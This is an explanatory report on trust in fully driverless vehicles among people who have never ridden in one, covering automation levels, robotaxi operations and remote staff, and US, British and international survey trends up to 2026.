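# Trust in fully driverless vehicles among people who have never ridden in one

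## What is a fully driverless vehicle, and what does it mean to trust one before riding?

A fully driverless vehicle carries people on public roads with nobody on board whose job is to drive. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which passengers hire through a phone app for a single trip. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the robotaxi business in the United States, and Amazon's Zoox and the carmaker Tesla are trying to catch up. Bishop reported in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) that more than nine in ten US adults had never ridden in one as of February 2026. Any opinions these people have of the vehicles were formed without riding in one, which affects what their trust can consist of and how researchers can measure it.

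### Levels of automation

Whether a car counts as driverless depends on who must act when the driving gets difficult. Engineers describe this with a scale from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, the professional body of vehicle engineers. The scale runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5.

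At Level 2 the car controls both its steering and its speed at once, for instance by holding its lane and its distance on a motorway, but this is driver assistance and the human is still the driver. SAE International (2021) told owners in a public summary chart that they are driving even with their feet off the pedals, because they must supervise constantly. They must also be ready to take control with or without warning, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. Brand names obscure this. Tesla sells a system called "Full Self-Driving" that needs constant human supervision, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey noted in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A simple test, from the online guide *Driving Automation Definitions*, is that a person who is supposed to pay attention is still driving.

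A Level 3 car does all of the driving in certain settings, such as traffic jams, and the person may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. Under an older SAE wording, which appears in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, a Level 3 system depends on the human to respond when it signals for help, while a Level 4 system must handle the situation even if the human does nothing.

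A Level 4 vehicle needs no human ready to take over, as long as it stays within the places and conditions its operator has set. Those limits may concern area, road type or weather, and they can change. Waymo took its California cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began to put them back at the end of July, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). A Level 5 vehicle would drive everywhere, in all conditions, but nobody had yet put one into real-world service when Ma, Gomez and colleagues reviewed the field in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025). When people call a robotaxi "fully driverless", they therefore mean a Level 4 car with an empty driver's seat or no driver's seat at all. SAE International gives a local driverless taxi as its example of Level 4 and treats the steering wheel and pedals as optional.

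A car can also drive itself without being driverless. The London cars that Uber runs with the British firm Wayve hold private-hire licences, so the law requires a human in them, as Popa explained in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). A passenger in one of those cars has not had the experience most survey questions are about.

### A trip from booking to exit

On a Waymo trip, the passenger enters a destination in the company's app and an empty car drives to the pickup point. According to Waymo's *Hailing your trip*, the passenger unlocks the doors from the app, up to four people get in and buckle up, and one of them taps "Start ride". If no one taps it for a while, a support agent calls into the car. If the passenger never reaches the car, it leaves, and Waymo may charge a fee.

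During the ride, passengers can play music, set the temperature and adjust the seats and windows. All other controls are off-limits under the rules in Waymo's *In-car features*. The car has a steering wheel and pedals, but Waymo tells riders not to touch them, even if the car stops unexpectedly or crashes. Riders can change the destination or add a stop during the trip, according to the company's statement in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. They can also call support at any time. If they want to end the trip early, they can tap "Pull over", but the automated system chooses a safe spot and controls how the car stops. An agent may then call to check on them.

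Accounts differ on how easily a passenger can leave a robotaxi mid-trip. Waymo says riders can pause the trip and get out whenever they like. One passenger in InsideEVs' *‘Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone ‘Trapped’ Inside a Waymo* said that the doors opened only after she threatened to write about the service on social media. A company representative replied that the riders had used the pull-over button, that the car had stopped, and that they could have left safely at any time. Either way, a passenger who wants to get out of a moving robotaxi depends on the system to stop the car first.

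Other operators let riders make much the same requests in vehicles with fewer manual controls. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* describes a Stop button that requests an immediate pull-over, ends the ride and calls support. Zoox's car also has no steering wheel, and its four seats face inwards. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) lists a touchscreen beside each seat, emergency call buttons and emergency door handles. Funk reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) that US regulators cleared Zoox in July 2026 to charge fares in up to 2,500 such vehicles over two years, subject to state and local approval. None of these buttons and handles is an override, a way to take over the steering or braking, and non-riders may well care about that.

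### What the remote staff do

For the most part, nobody in an office is driving a fully driverless vehicle, though people often suppose somebody is. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that SAE distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person advises a car that cannot work out how to proceed, and the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, a person takes over all the driving from a distance, which SAE does not count as automated driving.

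Waymo places its staff in the first group. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the company explains that its agents answer specific requests from the car, that the automated system can reject their advice, and that they do not watch any car continuously. About 70 agents were on duty at any moment in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, so no remote employee is waiting to brake if a car misses a pedestrian. The passenger's Support button connects to different staff, who talk to riders.

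Company staff can sometimes move a driverless car remotely when it is stopped or travelling slowly. Waymo acknowledged in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that its US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, which is remote driving by SAE's definition. Remote advice can also do harm. The same Senate office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

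All seven companies that the senator questioned refused to disclose how often staff step in. California's regulator has since made a partial answer possible. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote assistance stops for Waymo in the state in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. That rate overstates how often passengers experience a stop, because nearly half of the miles were driven without a rider. If the stops were spread evenly over the miles, passengers would experience about 2 for every 100 rides.

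### Where robotaxis run in late 2026

Waymo's service reached 14 US cities on 2 September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026) and Las Vegas two weeks later (Popa, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). In California, the company gave about 357,000 rides a week in September. Zoox also operates in Las Vegas, and Hyundai-owned Motional has offered driverless cars there through the Uber app since early December (Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2026). Several Chinese cities have similar services. Europe had none in October, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Much of the world's population, then, has never ridden in a driverless vehicle because no service operates where they live.

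### Trust before experience

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed that trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters, whether or not one can watch or control it. John Lee and Katrina See adapted the idea to machines in 2004, defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles* (Avetisian, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) builds on Lee and See's definition. The two definitions differ slightly, since a willingness is closer to action than an attitude is, but in both the person has something to lose and cannot be certain of the outcome.

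A robotaxi passenger fits this description closely. The passenger could be injured, can't inspect the software, and must trust it without controlling it, as in the last clause of the 1995 definition. A driver using Level 2 assistance needs less trust because that driver can brake. More trust is not always better, and Lee and See focused on calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is. People misuse a system when they trust it too much and avoid a useful one when they trust it too little.

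Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir sorted the sources of trust in automation into three layers in a 2015 review. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which varies with factors such as age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, so the same person may feel differently about a robotaxi at noon and in heavy rain at midnight. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, and has two parts. One part, commonly called initial trust, exists before any use and draws on reputation, news and experience with similar technology. The other part, which is "learned trust" in the everyday sense, forms during use, as the system performs well or badly.

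Someone in Tampa who has read about robotaxis and watched them go by, but never taken one, forms initial trust from a disposition to trust, some second-hand information and perhaps a guess about how a ride would feel. This person has had no feedback from a ride, so their trust does not respond to how smoothly the car would brake for a cyclist or whether it would hesitate at a junction. Years of using driver assistance do not provide that feedback, because the driver can overrule those systems.

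People can have a great deal of trust in driverless vehicles before they have ridden in one. Ma and colleagues found that 16 blind and low-vision people in Australia, none of whom held a driving licence, expressed high "faith" in driverless vehicles before a simulated ride in a people carrier with a silent human driver. The researchers had shown them a promotional film about Waymo beforehand and had recruited partly through organisations for blind people, so the result is weak evidence of how common such faith is. During the ride, the same participants wanted a good deal of information about what the vehicle was doing.

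Avetisian and colleagues tested whether they could change people's initial trust in self-driving cars. They randomly assigned 105 licensed US drivers to read either a favourable text about the cars or an unfavourable one that included figures for higher crash rates. The two groups' initial trust did not differ detectably. One group then watched videos of cars dealing with a series of hazards, while the other watched a car fail to detect an overturned lorry and hit it. After the videos, the groups' situational trust differed sharply. The researchers suspect that the texts were too general to matter. With only about fifty people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest effect of reading. Watching a crash on a screen also differs from riding, because the viewer is not at risk.

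### What surveys measure

Pollsters and researchers rarely measure trust alone, and headlines often use "trust" to mean a related attitude. The table below separates four attitudes, with an example question for each. The comfort question follows the one in Bishop's analysis, and the other three are invented.

| Measure | What the answer expresses | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A judgement about the vehicle | How much would you trust a driverless taxi to get you across town safely? |
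| Comfort | A feeling the person expects to have | How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car? |
| Willingness to ride | An intention | If a driverless taxi were available for your next trip, would you take it? |
| Support for deployment | A view about what others should be free to do | Should your city allow driverless taxis on its streets? |

One person can answer some of the four questions favourably and others unfavourably. Plenty of nervous flyers believe that aircraft are safe, and somebody might likewise trust a robotaxi and still dread the ride. A taxi driver might trust the technology completely and want it banned. Someone who never intends to ride might see no reason to stop others from riding. The word "acceptance" is therefore ambiguous, since writers use it both for willingness to ride and for willingness to allow the vehicles on the road. Some survey questions don't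 exactly match any of the four. In 2021 Pew Research Center asked whether widespread use of driverless cars would be good or bad for society, which is close to asking about support for deployment, but a person can expect a bad result and still oppose a ban. Answers about willingness to ride are only people's predictions of their own behaviour, and non-riders are making predictions about a situation they have never been in.

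Survey results also depend on who answers. A probability-based survey recruits people at random from the population, as Pew does for its panel by drawing home addresses, so researchers can estimate how far off the result may be by chance. An opt-in sample is made up of volunteers, such as the paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who took part in Avetisian and colleagues' experiment. These volunteers may differ from the public in ways that nobody can fully measure or correct.

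## How many non-riders say they would get in?

Most American non-riders say they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. Between a fifth and a third give a more favourable answer, depending on the question. The most reliable figures come from the Pew Research Center survey that Bishop analysed. Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults from its probability-based panel between 17 and 23 February 2026. Five per cent said they had ridden in a driverless car and 93% said they had not. When Pew asked all respondents how comfortable they would be riding in one, 7% chose "extremely" or "very" comfortable and 16% chose "somewhat". Seventy-one per cent chose "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, including 43% who chose "not at all".

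These national figures are close to those for non-riders, because only one adult in twenty has ridden in a driverless vehicle. Among people who had never ridden, 5% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 7% of all adults. Bishop separates riders from non-riders only at this top end of the scale, but the remaining non-rider figures can be estimated as ranges. Two in five riders were extremely or very comfortable, so at most three in five were uncomfortable. Given how few riders there are, between about 71% and 76% of non-riders must have been uncomfortable, and between about 17% and 23% at least somewhat comfortable. Riders affect the top-end figure more, because they make up roughly three in ten of the people who would be extremely or very comfortable.

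### A second American poll

YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a web poll of 1,112 adult US citizens in early May, asked whether respondents would "personally want to ride in a driverless car" if they had the opportunity. 13% said they definitely would and 19% that they probably would, while 22% said they probably would not and 33% that they definitely would not. Another 10% were not sure, and 4% had already ridden in one. Among those who had not, about 33% would want to ride and 57% would not.

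Sampling may help explain why 71% of Pew's respondents gave an unfavourable answer but only 55% of YouGov's did. YouGov draws on an opt-in panel, then weights the answers to match the citizen population on age, race, education, past vote and several other traits. Its stated margin of error, plus or minus 3.9 points, doesn't cover any bias in who volunteers.

The wording could also account for much of the gap, because one poll asked about comfort and the other about wanting to ride. The order of questions might have had the opposite effect, since the willingness question comes sixteenth in the published list, after items on worry and on deaths in traffic accidents. The polls differ in too many ways to show how much each difference contributed.

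### Britain and London

British adults look more reluctant than Americans. On 29 January, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 of them how willing they would be to ride in a fully driverless car, with no human driver on board, if the law allowed such cars on British roads. Only 7% were very willing and 16% fairly willing, while 25% were fairly unwilling and 43% very unwilling. In the same poll, 20% thought Britain should allow the cars and 62% thought it should not. Since more people were willing to ride than thought the cars should be allowed, at least a few of those willing to ride did not say the cars should be legal.

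Londoners seem a little keener. GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,053 residents by YouGov for the Greater London Authority, the capital's regional government. If driverless taxis were available in London, 29% said they would be likely to use them and 61% said unlikely. The six-point lead over Britain as a whole may reflect London's younger, more urban population, the question's focus on taxis in the respondent's own city rather than driverless cars in general, or both.

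Later in the year, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary of the eight publics, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reported that job losses were their greatest fear. The January question was about willingness and the November one was about comfort, so the difference between January's 68% and November's 73% does not show that opinion had hardened. In a September 2025 survey of more than 1,000 UK drivers by Consumer Intelligence, a research firm that serves insurers, a lower share, 54%, said they would not use a fully self-driving car, according to *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025).

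YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, also from November, found that most Londoners felt uncomfortable but tended to believe the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

The table gives the American, British and London results from 2026. "Favourable" includes every positive answer, however weak. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Place and month | Source | Subject of the question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neutral, unsure or no answer |
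|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, February | Bishop | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| US, May | YouGov | Wanting to ride (4% already had) | 32% | 55% | 10% |
| US, May | YouGov | Feeling safe as a passenger | 29% | 61% | 11% |
| US, May | YouGov | Allowing driverless taxis locally | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| Britain, January | YouGov | Willingness to be a passenger | 23% | 68% | 9% |
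| Britain, January | YouGov | Allowing the cars on British roads | 20% | 62% | 18% |
| London, June | GLA | Likelihood of using driverless taxis | 29% | 61% | 11% |
| London, June | GLA | Support for driverless taxis in London | 29% | 42% | 29% |

### How the question shapes the headline

Wording effects are easiest to see when the same people answer several questions. On 14 October 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 British adults three questions about driverless taxis. Only 17% said they would trust one a great deal or a fair amount. Twice as many (34%) said they would feel comfortable riding in one in at least some conditions, but most of them (22% of the sample) said only in good weather. If a driverless taxi and a taxi with a driver cost the same and were equally convenient, 6% said they would pick the driverless one and 85% the one with a driver.

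A newspaper could therefore accurately report that a third, a sixth or about one in seventeen Britons favour driverless taxis, depending on which result it chose. The weather question sets a condition that is easy to agree to. The forced choice measures preference between the new service and a familiar one, and the 85% includes anyone who would happily take either but slightly prefers a driver, so it is not the share who would refuse to ride. The 59% in the same poll who said they would not feel comfortable in any conditions is closer to a measure of refusal.

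The results also depend on which answers a survey offers. In London, as many people supported driverless taxis as said they were likely to use them, but only 42% opposed them, while 61% said they were unlikely to use them. Part of that difference must be real, but 23% said they neither supported nor opposed the taxis. The question about use had no middle answer, so anyone with a view had to choose likely or unlikely.

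Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,722 adults under 75 online in 31 countries between 21 November and 5 December 2025. On average, 36% would feel safe in a self-driving car, 36% would not, and 28% took neither side. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, where the question was whether people would feel safe "or not" in a car without a human driver, nearly two-thirds said they would not (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *Globally, nearly two-thirds of people would not feel safe in self-driving cars*). The comparison is loose because the polls covered different countries and took place four years apart. Middle answers help to explain the difference, since many of those who took neither side in the Ipsos survey would presumably have had to say "no" to a yes-or-no question.

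In both the American and the British polls, about twice as many people were unsure whether to allow driverless vehicles (18% in each country) as were unsure about riding in one (10% and 9%). People seem surer about whether they would ride than about what the policy should be. Excluding the unsure Americans would raise measured opposition to local driverless taxis from 51% to 62%. Uncertainty was higher still on a less familiar question. When Opinium, another polling company, asked people in the UK whether only firms from the UK or allied countries should be allowed to operate the vehicles there, 35% did not know.

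One survey question can support different headlines, depending on whether the writer counts "somewhat comfortable" as a yes. In Pew's results, 7% of Americans said they would be extremely or very comfortable, and nearly a quarter said they would be at least somewhat comfortable.

### Differences between countries

The broadest recent comparison comes from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutions ask the same questions in many countries. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, who rated from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would be "being transported in a driverless car". It counts ratings from 0 to 3 as uncomfortable, 4 to 6 as a middle group and 7 to 10 as comfortable. In the average country, 57% were uncomfortable.

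Discomfort was above average in the United States and highest in the Philippines, while people in Japan and South Korea were more at ease. The fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, which weakens the comparison because people in some countries answered years before people in others. The Philippine result still looks solid, because the Philippines also came last in the 2021 World Risk Poll, which used quite different wording. In that poll, 88% of people in the Philippines said they would not feel safe. Denmark came first, with only 46% saying they would feel safe.

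Knowing someone's nationality nevertheless does little to predict their attitude. Bautista and colleagues estimated that differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in the attitudes they studied, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest. National averages can still differ a good deal. By the usual formula for this kind of estimate, a 6% share would mean that in about two-thirds of countries, between 46% and 68% of people are uncomfortable.

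Recent evidence on China is favourable but limited. China was among the 31 countries in the Ipsos survey, which found Europeans and North Americans more likely than others to feel unsafe. Nana Bianca's *Which Countries Trust Self-Driving Cars the Most?* reproduces results from a 2024 survey called Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence. In China, 55% of respondents trusted self-driving cars "a great deal" or "a lot", compared with 51% in India, 19% in the United States and 14% in the UK. The question was about trust, not willingness to ride, and some respondents may have pictured a car with its owner behind the wheel.

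A country's ranking can depend on which answers are counted. Only 14% of Japanese respondents in the 2024 survey trusted self-driving cars a great deal or a lot, the same share as in the UK. But 52% of Britons did not trust the cars at all, against 21% of Japanese, because nearly two-thirds of the Japanese sample chose "a little". Japan also looks relaxed, perhaps for the same reason, in the International Social Survey Programme results, which count people at the low end of the scale. The pattern could reflect truly moderate opinions or a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, which survey researchers have often noticed among Japanese respondents.

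### Age, sex and income

Some American groups are far more willing to ride than others, though none is eager. The next table combines the "definitely" and "probably" answers to a question in YouGov's May poll about wanting to ride.

| Group | Would want to ride | Would not | Not sure | Already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42% | 41% | 13% | 5% |
| Women | 22% | 67% | 8% | 2% |
| Aged 18–29 | 42% | 38% | 15% | 4% |
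| Aged 30–44 | 35% | 43% | 16% | 6% |
| Aged 45–64 | 30% | 59% | 7% | 4% |
| Aged 65 and over | 18% | 76% | 4% | 1% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 29% | 56% | 13% | 2% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 28% | 61% | 7% | 4% |
| $100,000 or more | 39% | 46% | 8% | 8% |

The gap between men and women is the best supported of these differences. It is 20 points in a poll with more than 500 people of each sex. A probability-based survey by Pew Research Center in 2021 also found that men were more likely than women to want a ride. In the same survey, 27% of men were extremely or very comfortable sharing the road with driverless cars, compared with 15% of women. Men in London were also more likely than women to say they would use driverless taxis.

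Willingness falls steadily with age in the American poll. People aged 65 and over were also the most certain, with only 4% unsure and 47% saying they definitely would not ride. Huseyin reports that 46% of UK drivers over 65 would also "definitely not" ride. In London, however, 35- to 49-year-olds were the most likely users, ahead of young adults.

The income differences are harder to interpret. The margin of error for a single age or income group in the May poll is roughly 7 to 9 points, estimated from the margin for the whole sample, so the 10-point gap in willingness between the highest and lowest income groups could be chance. But 39% of people with family incomes under $50,000 said they definitely would not ride, compared with 20% of those with $100,000 or more, and that difference is too large to be chance.

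About 40% of people in the West would want to ride, compared with 26% in the Northeast. Westerners were also the most likely to say that driverless taxis already ran in their city or town. Politics made almost no difference, which is unusual for a contested technology in the United States. A third of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters wanted to ride, as did a third of Donald Trump's.

These are all associations, and the published tables break the answers down by only one trait at a time. Higher earners may be more willing because of their money, because more of them live in cities where they see the cars every day, or because more of them have degrees. A single poll also can't show whether today's 25-year-olds will become warier as they age or keep their present attitudes. Despite the differences between groups, Bishop found that few people in any age range, income level or region of the country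 would feel comfortable riding.

### What a hypothetical answer can and cannot measure

A question about a hypothetical ride measures people's general attitude to the idea, but it is a poor predictor of how many will ride. The answers are useful for comparing groups who were asked the same question at the same time, as in the table above, or for tracking opinion over the years if the wording stays the same.

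One reason is that the question usually leaves out things people would consider in a real decision, such as the price, the waiting time and the alternative. Answers to the British question about equal fares showed how much the alternative matters. The purpose of the trip can matter too. In April 2026, Opinium found that 28% of people in the UK would be likely to use a driverless vehicle to get to a medical appointment, and 28% to get to an airport. The company concluded that the public was more open to driverless vehicles for practical uses like these than in the abstract. But 28% is only five points above the 23% who told YouGov in January that they were willing to be passengers, and the two polls worded their questions differently.

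Respondents may also picture different vehicles. British respondents were asked about a vehicle with no human driver, and Londoners were told that the question meant taxis. Americans in the May poll were asked only about "a driverless car", which they might have taken to mean a Waymo, a car of their own, or a Tesla with its owner supervising. For the same reason, some of the 4% who said they had already ridden in one may have been in a car with somebody ready to brake.

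For most people the decision is also hypothetical, so answering "definitely not" or "probably" commits them to nothing. In the same poll, 59% of Americans said that driverless taxis were not available in their city or town, and another 22% did not know. The remaining 19% believed that the taxis did run locally, made up of 3% who had taken one and 16% who had not, so about five in six of those with an apparent opportunity had not used it.

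These polls only loosely compare what people say with what they do. Someone who has not taken a local driverless taxi may have refused to, but may equally own a car, seldom use taxis, or live outside the service area. People who say no in a survey may also still get in when a friend has booked the ride. A better test would record people's answers before a service opened in their city, then ask the same people a year later whether they had ridden. Pew is well placed to run one because its panel members answer repeated surveys, but with about one adult in twenty having ridden, it would need a large sample in the right cities.

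## Has trust grown as driverless taxis have spread?

Trust in driverless cars did not clearly grow in the United States between 2018 and 2025, although robotaxis went from trials to a paid service in those years. YouGov found a slight sign of change in May 2026. Respondents were more enthusiastic about the cars than in 2025 and more supportive of letting driverless taxis operate locally, but no more interested in riding in one. Only surveys that repeat the same question can show such a trend, because a change in wording can shift the results more than several years of news can.

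### Fear of riding since 2016

The longest series comes from the American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs. It has repeatedly asked US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. Three in four said they would be, according to Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016). The share was 78% in early 2017 and only 63% by the end of that year, as Korosec (2018), in *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars*, reported. It was back up to 73% in spring 2018, after two fatal crashes that March, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). The next survey put it at 71%, as the car-shopping site Cars.com noted in *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*

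In AAA's surveys, the share of drivers afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, which Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* described as the biggest rise since 2020. The share then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). AAA does not appear to have published a 2026 survey.

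Some of these changes are small enough to be chance. The 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. If the other waves were about as precise, chance is an unlikely explanation only for changes of roughly six points or more between two waves. The jumps of 2018 and 2023 are well above that threshold. The seven-point fall from 2023 to 2025 is just above it, but the five-point fall from 2024 to 2025 is below it.

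Drivers can also say they are unsure, so less fear does not necessarily mean more trust. In 2025, 13% said they would trust a driverless car, and about a quarter were neither afraid nor trusting. The trusting share had fallen from 15% in 2022 to 9% in 2024, so the 2025 rise recovered most of that loss.

The measured change in fear depends largely on the starting date. Fear fell by 17 points between early 2017 and 2025, but by only two points from late 2017, and it rose by six after 2022. AAA also changed its survey method. It dialled random landline and mobile numbers in 2017, but by 2025 it was using a probability-based panel, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. How people are asked may affect how readily they admit to fear, so comparisons across the whole period are only approximate.

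A more serious limit is that the series stops before most of the expansion. AAA ran its 2025 survey from 9 to 13 January, when Waymo's service was open to the general public only in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The series therefore can't show how people reacted as Waymo expanded to 14 cities and beyond.

### More trust in driver assistance, less in driverless cars

*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) is a better-documented source for the same period. Its publisher, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, is a research charity. Each summer it surveyed about 2,000 people aged 16 and over from a probability-based panel, collecting 13,910 responses over seven years. Respondents watched a video explaining the levels of automation, and the analysis covers only licensed drivers who said afterwards that they understood at least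 some of it. If a household took part in more than one year, the researchers kept one of its responses at random.

The trends were tested with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a particular answer change over time. In its simplest form, the model is log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × year, where p is the share of drivers giving that answer. If b is reliably below zero, the answer has become less common. This kind of model detects a steady change over seven years well, but it can miss a sharp fall followed by a recovery.

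Drivers' trust in Level 2 systems to prevent a crash rose over the period, while their trust in Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles fell. The fall was statistically significant among men, who are usually more willing to ride than women. Drivers also became less comfortable with the idea of fully automated taxis, ride-hailing cars, private cars, rental cars and buses, though not trains. When researchers asked which level people would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier, only Level 2's share rose, varying between 20% and 26%.

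The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety surveyed the same 316 drivers in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. More than half of those who had first preferred Level 4 or Level 5 automation later chose a lower level, and about half of those who had preferred little or no automation chose a higher one. Some movement towards the middle is inevitable, because someone who starts at Level 5 can only stay or move down, so the overall totals are more informative. The share preferring Level 4 or 5 fell from 34% to 25%, as calculated from the published percentages. About 54 people left those two levels and about 27 joined them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the group doesn't represent all drivers, and the full sample showed no significant trend in preference for either level.

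The study's question about taxis described Level 5 technology, while real robotaxis are Level 4. Trust in Level 4 also fell, so this mismatch probably doesn't change the direction of the result. The result may also reflect a selection effect. As driverless cars became better known, more people with only a casual interest may have qualified by saying that they understood the levels, and they may have been warier than the enthusiasts who qualified in 2019.

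### Signs of warming in 2026

YouGov's polls cover more of the recent expansion. YouGov asked US adult citizens several of the same questions in March 2025, September 2025 and May 2026. The table combines the stronger and weaker versions of each answer, such as "very" and "somewhat" enthusiastic.

| Answer | March 2025 | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars | 26% | 25% | 32% |
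| Support allowing driverless taxis locally | 25% | 24% | 31% |
| Would feel safe as a passenger | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| Would want to ride | 34% | 29% | 32% |
| Worried about the use of driverless cars | 70% | 75% | 69% |
| Expect widespread use to increase deaths and injuries | 34% | 42% | 34% |
| Think a driverless car is safer to ride in than one driven by an average person | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| Believe driverless taxis run in their city or town | 11% | 12% | 19% |

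Each poll has a margin of error of about four points, but the margin for a change between two polls is larger, because both results could be off. Combining the two polls' margins gives √(3.7² + 3.9²), or about 5.4 points, for September to May, and about 5.6 for March to May. Enthusiasm rose by six points from September to May, narrowly exceeding the margin, and by seven from March to May, also exceeding it. Support for local driverless taxis rose by the same amounts.

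By contrast, answers to the questions about riding showed no clear change between March 2025 and May 2026. The share who wanted to ride fell slightly, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Including people who had already ridden makes both figures 36%. The increase in the share who would feel safe as a passenger could also be chance. The share who believed that driverless taxis ran in their own city or town rose from 11% to 19%, without a matching increase in the share who wanted to ride.

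Worry and expected deaths both rose in the September poll, then returned to about their March levels in May. Comparing only September with May would make Americans seem to have become much less worried, when they were about as worried as they had been 14 months earlier, in March.

Enthusiasm rose most among people with family incomes of $100,000 or more, from 30% in YouGov's September poll to 44% in May. Among people with incomes under $50,000, it rose from 22% to 26%. Each income group contains only a few hundred people, but 14 points is more than chance would usually produce. Wealthier people may be seeing more of the cars, or they may warm to new technology sooner.

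The overall rise is still somewhat uncertain. All three samples came from an opt-in panel, and with eight questions and three pairs of polls, about one of the 24 comparisons would be likely to pass the test by chance. YouGov also began weighting its sample by region in May 2026, but this probably moved the total by less than a point, since enthusiasm ranged only from 25% in the Northeast to 39% in the West. The enthusiasm question came first on the published list in every poll, so the other published questions could not have influenced the answers to it.

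### Did publicised crashes change opinion?

The evidence that crashes reduce trust is strongest for 2018. That March, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Five days later, a Tesla driver died in California while using the company's driver assistance. Unlike a robotaxi, each car had a person behind the wheel, but news reports often discussed the two crashes together. AAA found that fear was ten points higher that spring than a few months earlier, and it attributed the continued fear in its next survey to high-profile accidents.

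If the crashes did cause the rise in fear, their effect lasted most of a year and was gone by 2022. The share of people who were afraid was still 71% in early 2019. But that share had already fallen 15 points during 2017 without a comparable event to explain it, so the ten-point rise in 2018 could also have had some other cause. The late 2017 figure may have been unusually low by chance, in which case part of the rise was a return to normal.

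The Cruise crash explains the rise in fear even less well, because it happened months after AAA's early 2023 survey found the big jump from 55% to 68%. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. AAA's next survey found 66%. Opinion might have worsened after the crash and recovered before that survey, but the national figures show no lasting increase in fear.

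Local opinion may have changed differently. In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 city voters, 42% thought the cars were a good thing and 18% had a negative view, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. Most voters were therefore not hostile to the cars three years after the crash. But without an earlier poll that asked the same question, we can't tell whether San Franciscans viewed them more favourably before it.

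In AAA's 2023 survey, 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision, Automotive Fleet reported. People who believe this may count a Tesla crash as a failure of driverless cars, so opinion could worsen even in a year without major robotaxi news.

To explain the wariness it found, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety pointed to coverage of robotaxis passing stopped school buses, driving through police scenes and making illegal U-turns, but it did not test this explanation. The best-known of those incidents reached the news in autumn 2025, after that year's interviews in July and August, so they cannot account for the decline the survey recorded.

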